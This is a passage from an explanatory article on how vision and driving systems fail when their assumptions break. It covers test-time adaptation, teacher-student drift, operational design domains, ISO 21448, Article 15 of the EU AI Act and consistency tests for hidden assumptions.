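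This remedy assumes that each batch contains the usual mixture of objects. If a signal averages 10 over all objects but 14 for dogs, subtracting the batch average normally leaves dogs with a value of about 4. In a batch that contains only dogs, the average is 14, and subtracting it removes the difference that identified them. Zhang and colleagues tested a network that had learned from photographs and also had to recognise drawings and paintings. When the images arrived grouped by category, the unchanged network was right 50.88 per cent of the time, while a method that recalculated the normalisation and averaged the answers for each image and its mirror image was right 22.58 per cent of the time.

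### Learning from its own mistakes

People in the touch experiments revised their assumption about light when touch showed them they had been wrong. A system that adapts without being given correct answers gets no such correction, and many methods treat the system's own answers as correct.

In one popular design, a "student" copy of the network learns from the answers of a "teacher" copy, and the teacher's weights slowly follow the student's. If the teacher mistakes a lorry in fog for a bus, the student learns the mistake and passes it back to the teacher, whose next answers are a little worse. After each batch, each weight in a typical teacher becomes 99.9 per cent of its old value plus 0.1 per cent of the student's. After 5,000 batches, less than 1 per cent of the teacher comes directly from the original network.

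*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) showed that short tests can hide this problem. On distorted ImageNet photographs, one form of adaptation raised accuracy from the original network's 18.0 per cent to 27.3 per cent over the usual test sequence, but accuracy averaged only 7.9 per cent when the sequence was repeated 20 times. With a teacher that never changed, the same method reached 28.8 per cent on the short test and 31.3 per cent on the long one. With another method, a very slowly changing teacher did better than a fixed one over 20 repetitions but had fallen well behind it by 100.

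Learning only from a model's confident answers can fail, because the confidence scores may be wrong too. *CTTA-T* (2025) adapted models that answer questions about text, and found that filtering by confidence did worse than not filtering because shifts in the data had produced confident mistakes.

Developers can also reset the network when it collapses, which usually means that it gives the same few answers to everything. According to *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), collapse is hard to recognise without correct answers to compare against, since a run of identical answers may only mean that the images are alike. In its experiments, unnecessary resets still helped, so a developer can tolerate some false alarms. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), a statistical monitor detected a deliberately caused collapse shortly after it began.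 However, the monitor relied on the network's own outputs, which may become unreliable when the network fails.

Asking people to label a few images is a better safeguard. Zhang and colleagues built a controller that requests labels for selected images and uses them to decide whether to adapt the network. For the images grouped by category, this raised accuracy from 22.58 to 51.28 per cent, slightly above that of the unchanged network. On CIFAR-10-C, it needed about 612 labels, compared with 7,065 for a similar method. People still have to supply the labels, which is easier for stored photographs than for images from a car in traffic.

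### Limiting where a system runs

Developers can also keep the assumption and use the system only where it holds. For automated vehicles, the engineering body SAE International calls the permitted conditions the operational design domain. These conditions can include the type of road, the area, the weather, the time of day and the speed. For example, a company might allow its cars to drive themselves only on mapped city streets, below 40 mph and when there is no snow.

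Restricting a self-driving car to certain conditions means the company cannot offer journeys outside them, and the car has to detect when it is about to leave them. A rule against driving in dense fog does nothing if the camera system cannot distinguish fog from an empty road. The car also needs a safe response when conditions change during a journey, such as handing over to a driver or pulling over.

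ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as when a camera works as designed but cannot detect a white lorry against a bright sky. Under the standard, developers identify conditions that could trigger such hazards, change the design or restrict its use, and test whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard classifies driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. The goal is to reduce both the known and the unknown hazardous scenarios.

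Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout their life. These include some systems used in recruitment, education and critical infrastructure. They must also cope as well as possible with errors or inconsistencies in the system or its environment, and the article mentions backup plans and redundancy as ways to do this. For systems that keep learning in use, developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later ones, a problem similar to the way student and teacher models degrade each other. The article sets no numerical threshold, so much will depend on technical standards.

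These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even then, Article 15 will not bind carmakers directly, because the Act leaves cars to vehicle-approval law. Future rules on AI under that law must take Article 15's requirements into account.

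### Assumptions that nobody has listed

Designers can list only the assumptions they have noticed. Someone who has never seen a road painting that looks like a hole will not write "no road paintings" into an operational design domain. ISO 21448 accounts for this by including unknown hazards, and some tests can expose an assumption before anyone has identified it.

One kind of test changes the input in a way that should not affect the answer. Nguyen and colleagues did this by cropping their photographs of street art. The painted surface stayed the same, so any difference between a model's two depth predictions was an error, which they could detect without measuring the true depth. Their score for this disagreement was about five times as high for a picture with an illusion as for an edited version without one. They had chosen photographs they expected to cause errors, but a developer could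 crop ordinary photographs at random and look for large disagreements.

A developer can also run the model on a photograph of a rough wall, run it again with the photograph upside down, and turn the second result back to compare the two. If bumps have become hollows, the model depends on some assumption about which way is up. Further tests can show whether that assumption is about light or viewpoint, for example by using a textured surface without smooth shading, as Liu and Todd did with people.

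A model can pass both tests by giving the same wrong answer before and after a change, for example by calling every surface flat, so developers also have to check accuracy. They can leave out of training every picture from one condition, such as a particular city or nighttime, and then measure accuracy on those pictures. This shows how much the system depends on conditions that the remaining pictures share, even if nobody knows which condition matters.

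Testing in real conditions can reveal problems that nobody thought to simulate, but it finds rare ones slowly. If a condition occurs on one drive in 10,000, a test of 10,000 drives has about a 37 per cent chance of missing it. A system that makes a false assumption about that condition could then complete every drive without a mistake.
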